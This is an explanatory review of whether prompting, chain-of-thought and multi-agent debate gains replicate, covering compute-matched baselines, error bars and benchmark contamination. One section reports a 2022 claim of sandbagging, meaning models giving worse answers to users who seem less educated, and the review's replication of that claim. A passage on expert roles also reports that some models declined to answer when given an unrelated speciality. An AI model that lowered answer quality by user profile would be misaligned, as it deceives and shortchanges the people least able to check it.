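# Do inference-time reasoning and debate techniques replicate across models and tasks?

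## What counts as a replicated gain

An inference-time technique is a way of using a trained language model without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model's answer to a question can still vary widely with how a user words the prompt, how many answers the user collects and what the user does with them. Since 2022 researchers have published many such techniques, usually reporting that accuracy on some test rose by several percentage points. A few are also relevant to supervising AI. If two models arguing against each other help a weaker judge find the truth, people might use the same arrangement to check systems more capable than themselves.

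Inference is the stage at which a trained model produces text. The model processes text as tokens, which are short units such as words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. The pick is usually partly random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it takes less probable ones more often. One complete answer is called a sample. Two samples for the same question can differ, so one may be right and the other wrong. Researchers measure accuracy as the percentage of questions the model answers correctly on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers.

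The simplest techniques change only the wording of the prompt. Expert prompting assigns the model a role, such as an experienced physicist. Emotional prompting adds a sentence about how much the answer matters to the user, and re-reading repeats the question. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before the final answer. Developers now also train reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought without being asked.

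Other techniques use more computation on the same question. Self-consistency samples several answers independently from one model and returns the most common one, while a reasoning model can use the extra tokens for a single longer chain of thought. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without outside information about whether it was right. Critique-and-revise methods use a similar loop to make harmful or biased answers safer.

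Other techniques use several model instances. In multi-agent debate, the instances read one another's answers over some rounds and settle on one, usually by vote. They may be copies of one model or different models, and they may all receive the same evidence or each receive part of it. Agent teams split a task between instances with separate roles, such as programmer and tester, and often have access to tools. In judged debate, models argue before a separate, usually weaker judge, who decides which answer is correct. In some experiments the judge sees the same evidence as the debaters, while in others the judge cannot see the text that the question is about and depends on what the debaters quote from it. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer before the judge. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend.

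### Replication and the four tests

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) re-tested several prompting techniques and adopted Roger Peng's 2011 distinction between reproduction and replication. Reproduction means reanalysing the original data to verify the published result, while replication means testing the claim on new data. Here, new data usually means new questions, new models or both.

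Reproduction catches mistakes in the analysis, which do occur. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that a widely used scoring program accepted only about 70% of the reference solutions to MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, although all of those solutions were correct by definition. But a result can be reproducible and still hold only for the models and questions in the original paper. When a replication fails, either the original claim was wrong or it was true but did not generalise. The difference matters little to someone deciding whether to use a technique today, but it does matter to someone trying to understand why the technique ever worked.

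Four tests help show how far a gain extends. One is to strengthen the baseline, which is the simpler method the technique is compared with. In many original papers, the baseline was one response from one model, with no extra samples or rounds. A technique that calls the model six times has an advantage over that baseline, whatever the calls contain. A fairer comparison is with self-consistency, or with a single prompt written with equal care.

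The next test is equal compute, which needs a longer explanation and gets one below.

Testing a prompting technique on newer models is useful because the prompt may have helped older models by supplying something that newer ones learn in training. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect this is true of chain-of-thought prompting, since many recent models write out their steps by default. Companies also update their models without saying exactly when or how, so a model may change even when its product name stays the same.

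A gain should also be tested on other tasks, since a gain in arithmetic may not carry over to factual questions or code. Papers on rival techniques have often used different benchmarks, which makes their results hard to compare. The quality of the questions matters too. Using a simple script, Vaugrante and colleagues found punctuation faults in 10.9% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a popular multiple-choice benchmark. They also found questions in several benchmarks that made no sense or had wrong answers recorded as correct. They picked 150 faultless questions from each benchmark by hand, which made the data cleaner but the sample small.

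### What equal compute means

A compute-matched comparison allows both methods the same amount of some stated resource. The hard part is choosing the resource. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) considers money, total tokens and the number of queries to the model. Money is the combined cost of input and output tokens, which are priced separately. Where output tokens cost more, a method that uses mostly input tokens compares better on money than on total tokens. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a framework for evaluating multi-agent systems, also records thinking tokens (those inside a model's reasoning block), delay, the number of independent samples and the use of outside tools.

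These measures can give different results for the same experiment. Suppose three copies of a model debate for two rounds. They make six calls, the same number as six independent samples, but the debate uses more tokens because each copy also reads what the others wrote in the first round. A count of thinking tokens alone would omit most of that reading. Debate can also cause a longer delay, because the second round cannot start until the first has ended, whereas six independent samples can run in parallel and take about as long as one. Two studies can therefore both report "equal compute" in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. Of nine published studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited, none held delay constant, so they don't show whether parallel agents reach a given accuracy sooner than a single model working in sequence.

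Nobody can equalise all of these at once, but a verdict rarely needs exact equality. Wang and colleagues argue that a strategy is effective only if it beats a baseline with an equivalent budget, and *PACE* turns that idea into a one-sided rule. The experimenter names the resource before looking at the results. A gain then counts only if the technique beats a baseline that used at least as much of that resource. If a baseline that used no more did as well, the gain is ruled out. If the technique beats a baseline that used less, the comparison is inconclusive, because the extra resource might account for the whole difference.

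A finding of no gain is stronger than a finding of a gain. One low-compute baseline that does as well as the technique is enough to rule out a gain. Beating a high-compute baseline establishes a gain over that baseline only, because there may be a better way to use the same number of tokens on a single model.

An example with invented numbers shows the rule at work. One answer from a model scores 70% on some benchmark. A vote over three samples scores 76%. A debate among three copies, which starts from those same three answers and continues for a second round, scores 75%. Against the single answer, debate appears to gain 5 points. The vote splits that figure in two:

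75 − 70 = (76 − 70) + (75 − 76) = 6 − 1

Sampling adds 6 points and communication subtracts 1. The vote must have used less compute than the debate, because the debate includes the three opening answers plus further exchanges. Ignoring sampling error for now, the rule therefore excludes a gain from debate here. If the debate had scored 78%, the experimenter would have needed a larger vote to settle the question.

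How much larger depends on the tokens. For a debate, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the formula

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where k is the number of independent samples that cost as many tokens as one debate, K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the length of an answer as a share of the tokens in one whole sample (prompt plus answer). The first term counts the calls: K agents answer in each of T rounds, and every call costs a prompt and an answer, which is the price of one sample. The other term counts the reading. From the second round on, each of the K agents reads the K − 1 answers that its peers gave in the round before, and each of those answers adds a fraction r of a sample.

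With three agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt, so that r = 0.5, the formula gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 9. A fair comparison for that debate is therefore a vote over nine samples. If such a vote scored 77% in the invented example, the apparent gain of 5 points would be the sum of 6 points from the first three samples, 1 point from the six further samples that the same tokens could have produced, and −2 points from communication. This breakdown shows where the difference arises but doesn't explain what went wrong in the discussion.

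The formula assumes that all answers have the same length and that agents read only their peers' latest messages. If each agent also rereads its own previous answer, the figure in the example rises from 9 to 10.5, and if agents reread the whole transcript each round, the cost grows with the square of the number of rounds. Measured token counts are better where they exist, but the formula shows how much comparisons by calls and by tokens can differ. Wang and colleagues compared debates with six agents and three rounds, or 18 calls, with up to 20 independent samples. The number of calls is similar, but at r = 0.5 the formula would put the token cost of such a debate at 48 samples. The researchers plotted accuracy against both tokens and calls.

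### Sampling error

All the percentages so far have a sampling error that most papers in this field don't report. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that its makers could have written. The score then estimates accuracy on the whole pool. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n questions is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. A score of 75% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.1 points, which gives an interval from about 69% to 81%.

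On a benchmark of that size, comparing only the averages would not distinguish either the 5-point gain in the invented example or the 1-point loss from chance. The interval around the difference between 75% and 76% would be about 8.4 points either way. Comparing the methods question by question gives a narrower interval, because they tend to get the same questions right. Suppose only the vote is right on 11 of the 200 questions, only the debate is right on 9, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. The difference is still 1 point, but the interval shrinks to about 4.4 points either way. This paired comparison requires no extra data when both methods have answered the same questions, and Miller recommends it whenever it is practical.

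Small benchmarks are still a serious limitation. In one of Miller's worked examples, which assumes plausible variances, a difference must be at least 13.2 points for a paired test on 198 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Taking ten samples per question for each method lowers that minimum to 7.5 points. Detecting a 3-point difference requires about 970 questions, even with the randomness of individual answers removed entirely.

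Published error bars, where they exist, are often too narrow. Questions that share a passage of text or are translations of one another are not independent evidence, and accounting for this on one reading benchmark made the standard error about three times as large. Messing (2026), as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical evaluation pipelines understate standard errors by 40 to 60%. Random sampling of answers also adds noise. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for calculating error bars, notes that two runs of one model can produce scores further apart than the published difference between two separate models.

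The error also limits what a failed replication can establish. A difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold when its 95% interval includes zero, but the interval includes other values too. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) compared configurations of a multi-agent system to find how large a difference noise alone could produce. One of the two seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) gave a gap of 18 points, which did not replicate. Over 200 pairs from both seeds, one comparison gave a difference of 5 points, with an interval from −2 to +12. That is no evidence of a gain, but it is hardly evidence of zero, since a gain of 10 points would also fit the data. Showing that a technique makes no difference worth having requires an equivalence test, in which the experimenter sets in advance the largest difference that would not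 matter, say 2 points, and collects enough data for the whole interval to fall within that margin.

### Saturated and leaked benchmarks

Adding questions to a benchmark does not make a gain easier to detect if the questions are unsuitable. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and their scores no longer differ reliably. Its index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the error expected for a test of that size. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index uses a smaller expected error for larger tests. The study also found that keeping test questions private made no difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this evidence is weak.

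Gains are hard to detect when a model already answers almost every question correctly. A technique that fixes a third of the remaining errors of a model scoring 97% would be valuable, but it would raise the score by only 1 point, or two questions in 200. A null result from a strong model on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence against a technique. This problem gets worse each year for replications that reuse the original questions to stay close to the original study, because newer models score higher on them.

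Leaked test questions can make a gain look larger or smaller than it is. Developers train models on text from the internet, where benchmarks circulate, so a model may have seen the test questions and their answers in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant, by letting them continue writing after they had answered a benchmark question. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the right answers, although none of that text was in the prompt. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems on which many inference-time techniques became known. Its average score across 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four at 85.2, but fell to 68.6, the lowest, when leaked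 items earned no credit. That adjustment is severe, since the model might have solved some of the leaked problems without recalling the answers. The extent of leakage also varied enormously between models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced under 1% of GSM8K.

Benchmark contamination can raise a score by more than the gains this report examines. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports on a small model trained on clean data plus three passes through six benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 10.8 points higher than that of the same model after a similar amount of training on clean data alone.

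Leaked test questions can distort a comparison between two techniques on the same model if they help one technique more than the other. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the benefit of the leak disappeared, which suggests the models had memorised text rather than learned mathematics. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on ten copies or fewer, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one unlikely token is enough to make a model lose the memorised solution. A single answer at temperature 0 could therefore keep the benefit of a leak that a vote over more random samples would lose, and the comparison would understate how much voting helps on new questions. Their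 largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial systems, so it is uncertain how strongly this effect distorts published comparisons.

Leaks can also create the appearance of a gain where none exists. Several groups had found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some answers over others, improved the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, but completed none from a benchmark newer than the model. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced a steady improvement. Random rewards are used in training, not at inference, but a prompt or second pass that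 happened to trigger recall of memorized answers would look just as good on a leaked benchmark. Wu and colleagues recommend testing on uncontaminated questions and on more than one family of models. Either precaution would have exposed the error here, the second because random rewards had done little or nothing for Llama from the start.

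## Expert roles, emotional appeals and repeated questions

The inference-time techniques that use the least compute only add text to the prompt. They need no extra samples or rounds, so matching compute is rarely the main difficulty in judging them. It is harder to show that a gain holds against an ordinary prompt, on newer models and on other kinds of task. Three such techniques became well known in 2023: giving the model an expert role, telling it that the answer matters, and repeating the question.

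### The original results

In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 describe a suitable expert for each request, guided by three handwritten examples, and then answer in that role. For a request to describe the structure of an atom, GPT-3.5 wrote a long paragraph beginning "You are a physicist specialized in atomic structure". On 500 randomly chosen requests, GPT-4 acted as judge and preferred the expert answer 48.5% of the time and the ordinary answer 23% of the time. They did not measure how often the answers were correct. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and models that act as judges tend to favour longer answers.

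Li, Wang and colleagues tested emotional appeals instead in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023). They wrote eleven sentences based on psychological theories of motivation, such as "This is very important to my career", and added them to the end of ordinary prompts. They tested this method, EmotionPrompt, on six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4. They reported relative improvements of 8% on 24 fairly simple tasks from the Instruction Induction collection and 115% on 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench. In a separate study, 106 people rated GPT-4's open-ended writing, and the emotional prompts raised the ratings by 10.9% on average.

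Re-Reading has a more specific rationale. A language model processes a prompt from left to right, and its representation of each token can draw only on the tokens before it. A word problem usually ends with the question, so the model processes all the figures before it reaches the question. In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) therefore gave the whole problem twice, with the line "Read the question again:" in between, so that every token in the second copy could draw on the complete first copy.

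Repeating the question raised the accuracy of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, by an average of 3.8 points across seven arithmetic datasets, or by 2.2 points when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. ChatGPT improved in 71% of the tests. Repetition also improved on a stronger baseline, in which ChatGPT reasoned step by step and took a vote over ten samples, raising its GSM8K score from 85.75% to 86.88%. Accuracy peaked at two or three readings and then fell.

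### Choosing the best of eleven sentences

The 115% figure for emotional prompts depends on a choice made after the results were in. Li and colleagues scored BIG-Bench on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is the level of human experts. They added their sentences to two sets of prompts, one written by people and one written by a program called APE. These are the scores averaged over the six models:

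| Original prompts | No emotional sentence | Average of all eleven | Best of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| Written by a program | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

The best of the eleven sentences improved the human-written prompts by 17% and the machine-written ones by 213%, for a mean of 115%. Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated the gain using the average of all eleven sentences and got 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% across all the benchmarks. The BIG-Bench gain is less than half a point on the 100-point scale.

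The BIG-Bench figure covers only the human-written prompts. On the machine-written prompts, even the average emotional sentence more than doubled the score, to 5.20, mostly because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. But that is still only about half of what the human-written prompts scored with no emotional appeal, so someone with a bad prompt would have gained more by rewriting it.

Picking the best of several prompts produces an apparent gain even when none of them works. Suppose the eleven sentences have no effect, but chance moves each score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of eleven independent scores will then exceed the true accuracy by about 3.2 points on average, because the expected maximum of eleven draws from a normal distribution is 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. Real scores on the same questions are partly correlated, which reduces the bias but does not remove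 it. Choosing the sentence on one set of questions and measuring its gain on another avoids the bias.

### The 2024 replication

Vaugrante and colleagues tested all three techniques on new questions in June 2024, along with step-by-step prompting and a claim about "sandbagging". They ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 at temperature 0. Their 750 hand-checked questions came in equal numbers from CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, NumGLUE, ScienceQA and a set of cognitive reflection tests, puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For the emotional prompts, they avoided the selection problem by picking one of the original sentences at random for each question. They left out "Are you sure?" because models tended to reply to it instead of solving the task.

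| Change to the prompt | Average change in accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert role | +1% | Not significant (p = 0.21) |
| Emotional sentence | +1% | Not significant (p = 0.74) |
| Step-by-step instruction | 0% | Not significant (p = 0.8) |
| Highly educated user | −1% | Not significant (p = 0.20) |
| Poorly educated user | −1% | Not significant (p = 0.27) |
| Repeated question | At most +2% on the other four models | Significant on both Llama 3 models only |

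The two rows about users concern sandbagging, or giving worse answers to people who seem less able to check them. Perez and colleagues reported this effect in 2022. In the replication, one biography described the user as an internationally acclaimed molecular biologist and another as a man who had left school after third grade. Accuracy was only 0.1% higher for the less educated users. However, the original experiment used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common falsehoods. A model might repeat a popular myth to an uneducated user and still solve that user's arithmetic problem correctly, so the replication limits the claim but does not refute it.

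The sample is too small to rule out modest gains. At 75% accuracy, the 95% interval for the difference between two scores on 150 questions is about 10 points either way, unless the test compares the answers question by question. The paper's chi-square values appear to come from a test that does not. This explains why the smaller Llama model's gain of 8.7 points from emotional sentences on CommonsenseQA was not significant. With all 750 questions, the interval for one model is still about 4.4 points either way, which is more than the average gain of 2.7 points that Vaugrante and colleagues calculate from the original Re-Reading results. Only the averages over all six models are precise enough to make a general gain of more than about 3 points unlikely.

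The positive result for Llama 3 is much firmer. Its chi-square values, 13.1 for the smaller model and 19.4 for the larger, correspond to p-values of about 0.0003 and 0.00001. Even among 36 comparisons (six prompt changes on six models), a result as strong as either would rarely appear by chance.

The replication also departs from the originals in ways that favour a null result. The only expert description it prints is of someone who simplifies complicated ideas and has good common sense, whereas ExpertPrompting wrote a description of a specialist for each request. The plain prompts required only that the final answer follow a marker, so models could reason first, and GPT-4o's answers to them averaged 531 characters. If a technique works by making a model process the question more thoroughly, this reasoning may already provide the same benefit. The replication also wrongly criticises Re-Reading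 for using only 112 tasks. Re-Reading ran 112 experiments, on datasets of between 254 and 2,376 questions each.

### Later tests of roles

In most larger tests, expert roles have not improved accuracy. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, put roles in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Across four model families and 2,410 factual questions, adding a role did not improve accuracy compared with using none.

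Researchers at the Wharton School reached a similar conclusion on much harder material in the fourth of their *Prompting Science* reports, in 2025. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, they tested six models on nearly 200 PhD-level questions and 300 more of similar difficulty. Expert roles gave no consistent gain, and matching the expertise to the subject made little difference. The few gains were small and limited to particular models. Telling a model to answer as a toddler reduced accuracy in four of the six. Some models given the wrong speciality declined to answer on the grounds that they lacked the expertise, sometimes in more than 10 of 25 attempts at a question. The same group's 2025 report on threatening models or offering them tips also found no general gain in accuracy.

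Some evidence is more positive. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert roles often helped or made no difference across its tasks and models, and only occasionally did harm. Adding irrelevant details to the role, such as a name or a favourite colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models.

Roles have a clearer effect on the kind of answer a model gives. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, collected answers from GPT-4o mini to 1,140 open-ended questions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score them from 1 to 5 on six qualities. When a program chose a suitable role for each question, the average score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92. Clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.01. Roles improved the overall score on requests for advice, and in medicine and psychology, where cautious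 and structured guidance is useful. The plain prompt did better when the user wanted a concept explained. But the differences in overall score were small and depend on how a model judge weighs depth against clarity.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found a similar trade-off in more recent models, with a larger downside. They took tasks from real conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role, and wrote a version of each with the role and a version without it. Both versions included the same checkable instructions, such as a word count or a fixed closing phrase. With the role, expert depth rose by 7.7% of the scoring scale for GPT-5.4, 10.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and 18% to 20% for four Qwen3.5 models. It hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama 3.3-70B. But the share of responses that followed every instruction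 fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models.

A program checked whether the answers followed the instructions, so that second result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. A model scored depth, but three human raters agreed well with its depth scores, and the gain remained after Ji and colleagues adjusted for length. With roles, most models also added slightly more unsupported specifics, such as statistics and named institutions. That increase disappeared after the length adjustment, so it seems to come from the longer answers. A role is therefore useful for setting the tone and depth of advice, but a poor choice when the output must follow an exact format.

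### Later tests of emotional appeals

Emotional wording has had a weaker effect. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, placed a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero for Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, although results varied more on questions about social situations. Stronger emotional wording had little additional effect. On a subset of medical questions, sentences written by people gave the same pattern as those written by GPT-4o. The study's sentences express the user's feelings, whereas those in EmotionPrompt encourage the model or stress how much the answer matters, so this is not an exact replication.

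The same researchers then trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question, and they report more reliable gains from it than from any fixed emotion. Unlike the best-of-eleven figure, this result relies on choices learned from separate training questions, so it is a fair test of whether emotional wording can help. The method requires a training set with known answers. Zhao and colleagues did not show that emotion itself is responsible for the gains, and other rewordings might work as well as the six they used, which are somewhat arbitrary.

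### Later tests of repetition

Repetition has the best evidence of the three, but that evidence comes from models told not to reason before answering, a limitation that matters more each year. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent the entire prompt twice, without the line about reading again, to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Repetition was significantly better in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worse in none. The threshold was a lenient p < 0.1, but chance alone would have produced only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses.

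Half of the 70 tests used formats that suit the technique. In 21, the answer options came first, so without repetition the model had to process them before the question. Another 14 used two tasks that the researchers designed to demonstrate the effect. In one of these tasks, the model had to give the 25th name in a list of 50, and repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. Even if all 35 of these tests were wins, at least 12 wins came from tests with ordinary formats.

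Repetition doubles the input, so the extra tokens alone might have explained the gain. To check this, Leviathan and colleagues padded the original prompt with full stops to the same length, and accuracy did not improve. Repetition therefore beats a baseline matched for input-token compute. It did not make the answers longer, and it increased response time only for very long prompts on Anthropic's models.

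The gain from repeating a prompt mostly disappears when the model reasons. When Leviathan and colleagues asked for step-by-step answers, repetition helped in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. They suggest that reasoning often begins by restating the prompt, which has much the same effect as repeating it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, also found that repeating only the text of a question helped less when the prompt allowed reasoning than when it asked for a direct answer. Repeating a text question is therefore unlikely to help much with a current reasoning model.

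*Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets, HotPotQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions. Leviathan and colleagues point out that this experiment repeated only the question part of the prompt. A second copy of the question may add little if most of the difficulty lies in an accompanying passage, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

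With images, repetition still helps when models reason. A model usually processes an image before the question about it, and written reasoning cannot revise how it encoded the image. Zhang and colleagues repeated both the image and the question on 12 benchmarks, with prompts that allowed reasoning. Average scores rose by 1.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 1.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the 95% intervals excluded zero for all three. The gains were similar whether or not the models reasoned first. Part of the benefit may come from extra computation, because on some models a blank image between two copies of the question also improved reasoning.

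## Asking a model to think step by step

Chain-of-thought prompting uses more compute than assigning a role or adding an emotional sentence, because a few extra words in the prompt can add hundreds of tokens of reasoning to the output. The gains first reported for it were also much larger, often tens of percentage points.

### The two original prompts

A few-shot prompt gives the model some solved examples before the new question, usually with only the final answer to each. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the working to each answer. In one of their examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer explains that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The new question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 after examples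 with bare answers, but after examples with working it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and tested five families of models on arithmetic word problems. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 17.9% to 56.9% for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model and from 15.6% to 46.9% for the largest GPT-3 model. Gains were smaller where models already did well. On the easier ASDiv set, PaLM improved only from 72.1% to 73.9%. Small models often became less accurate, and the researchers concluded that the technique needed a model of around 100 billion parameters.

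Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that worked examples were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then sent the question and the model's reasoning back with a phrase that prompted a final answer. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. PaLM 540B improved by similar amounts. Text-davinci-002 still did better with eight worked examples than with the phrase, scoring 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K.

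The exact phrase mattered less than whether it encouraged reasoning. Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, and the nine that encouraged reasoning scored between 45.7% and 78.7%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as no phrase. The second-best phrase scored 77.3%, so picking the best one matters less here than it did for emotional sentences.

Some of the other gains came from a weak baseline. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the phrase appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the baseline model was probably failing to give a usable yes or no. When Kojima and colleagues prompted for the final answer with the words "The answer is" instead, the baseline rose to 54.3%, 2 points above step-by-step reasoning at 52.3%. The same change barely affected the gains on MultiArith and GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, step-by-step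 reasoning scored lower than the baseline with either wording.

### Why written steps can help

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to answer immediately, it must do the whole calculation within the few tokens of the answer. Writing out steps gives the model more tokens, and therefore more computation, and also stores partial results. Once the model has written that 3 apples are left, it can use that 3 when producing every later token and only has to add 6.

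Wei and colleagues tried to separate the benefit of extra computation from the benefit of writing down intermediate steps. They had models write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation that solves the problem. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning, which suggests that the content of the steps matters. The control is imperfect because an equation is much shorter than a full chain of thought. Accuracy also stayed near the baseline when the model gave its reasoning after the answer, so worked examples probably don't help only by activating relevant knowledge.

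The benefit comes mostly from carrying out a calculation, and much less from planning it. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, had models translate each problem into a short Python program and then find the program's output in one of several ways. These are the accuracies of Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K and on GSM8K-Hard, which has the same problems with larger numbers:

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
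|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 39.1% | 12.8% |
| Program, then immediate answer | 42.2% | 15.8% |
| Program, then step-by-step working | 94.7% | 49.7% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 96.1% | 47.8% |
| Program run by a computer | 94.4% | 68.0% |

Writing the program added only 3 points, although the program contained the whole plan. Working through it step by step added another 52 points on GSM8K and 34 on GSM8K-Hard. With larger numbers, the model made more mistakes in its written arithmetic, and running the program scored about 20 points higher than an ordinary chain of thought. When a model can use a calculator or run code, doing so is the stronger baseline for such problems.

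### Which tasks benefit

Sprague and colleagues also measured how far the gains extend beyond mathematics. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with immediate answers on the same model and dataset. Those papers contained 1,218 such comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1% without it.

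They then ran their own tests on 14 models and 20 datasets, using a step-by-step instruction without examples:

| Type of task | Immediate answer | Step by step | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning (such as murder mysteries) | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

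The figure for mathematics is probably too low. One of its four datasets is GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28% on it with either prompt, close to the 25% that guessing would give, and GPT-4o did no better than the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It seems more likely that the setup or scoring was faulty than that every model was guessing. On the other three datasets, the average gain was about 37 points.

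These results also overturn the early conclusion about model size. Llama 3.1 8B has less than a tenth of the 100 billion parameters that Wei and colleagues thought necessary, yet its score on GSM8K rose from 18.5% to 85.4%. The requirement evidently applied only to the models available in 2022.

The best-known finding of Sprague and colleagues is that immediate answers on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, were almost as accurate as reasoned ones unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. They attribute up to 95% of the gain on MMLU to questions with an equals sign, but the share varies widely between models, from 94% for Llama 3.1 70B to 58% for GPT-4o and only 10% for Llama 2 7B. GPT-4o gained 4.2 points in total, 2.4 of them from the tenth of questions with an equals sign, which works out at about 23 points on those questions and 2 points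 on the others. The pattern is clearer on MMLU Pro, a harder version with more calculation, where questions with an equals sign typically accounted for almost 90% of the gain.

Gains outside mathematics and logic are small but not always zero. Across the knowledge, soft-reasoning and commonsense datasets, 59 of 182 comparisons showed a significant gain after a strict correction for the number of tests. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, where mathematics questions account for most of the gain. Another ten were on StrategyQA, a dataset of questions designed to need several steps.

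None of these comparisons holds compute constant, as Sprague and colleagues acknowledge. When asked to reason on CommonsenseQA, GPT-4o wrote an average of 1,086 characters before its answer, compared with 10 when asked to answer immediately, and scored 0.8 points lower. An average gain of less than a point could easily disappear against a baseline that used the same number of tokens in another way, but a gain of 37 points is much less likely to.

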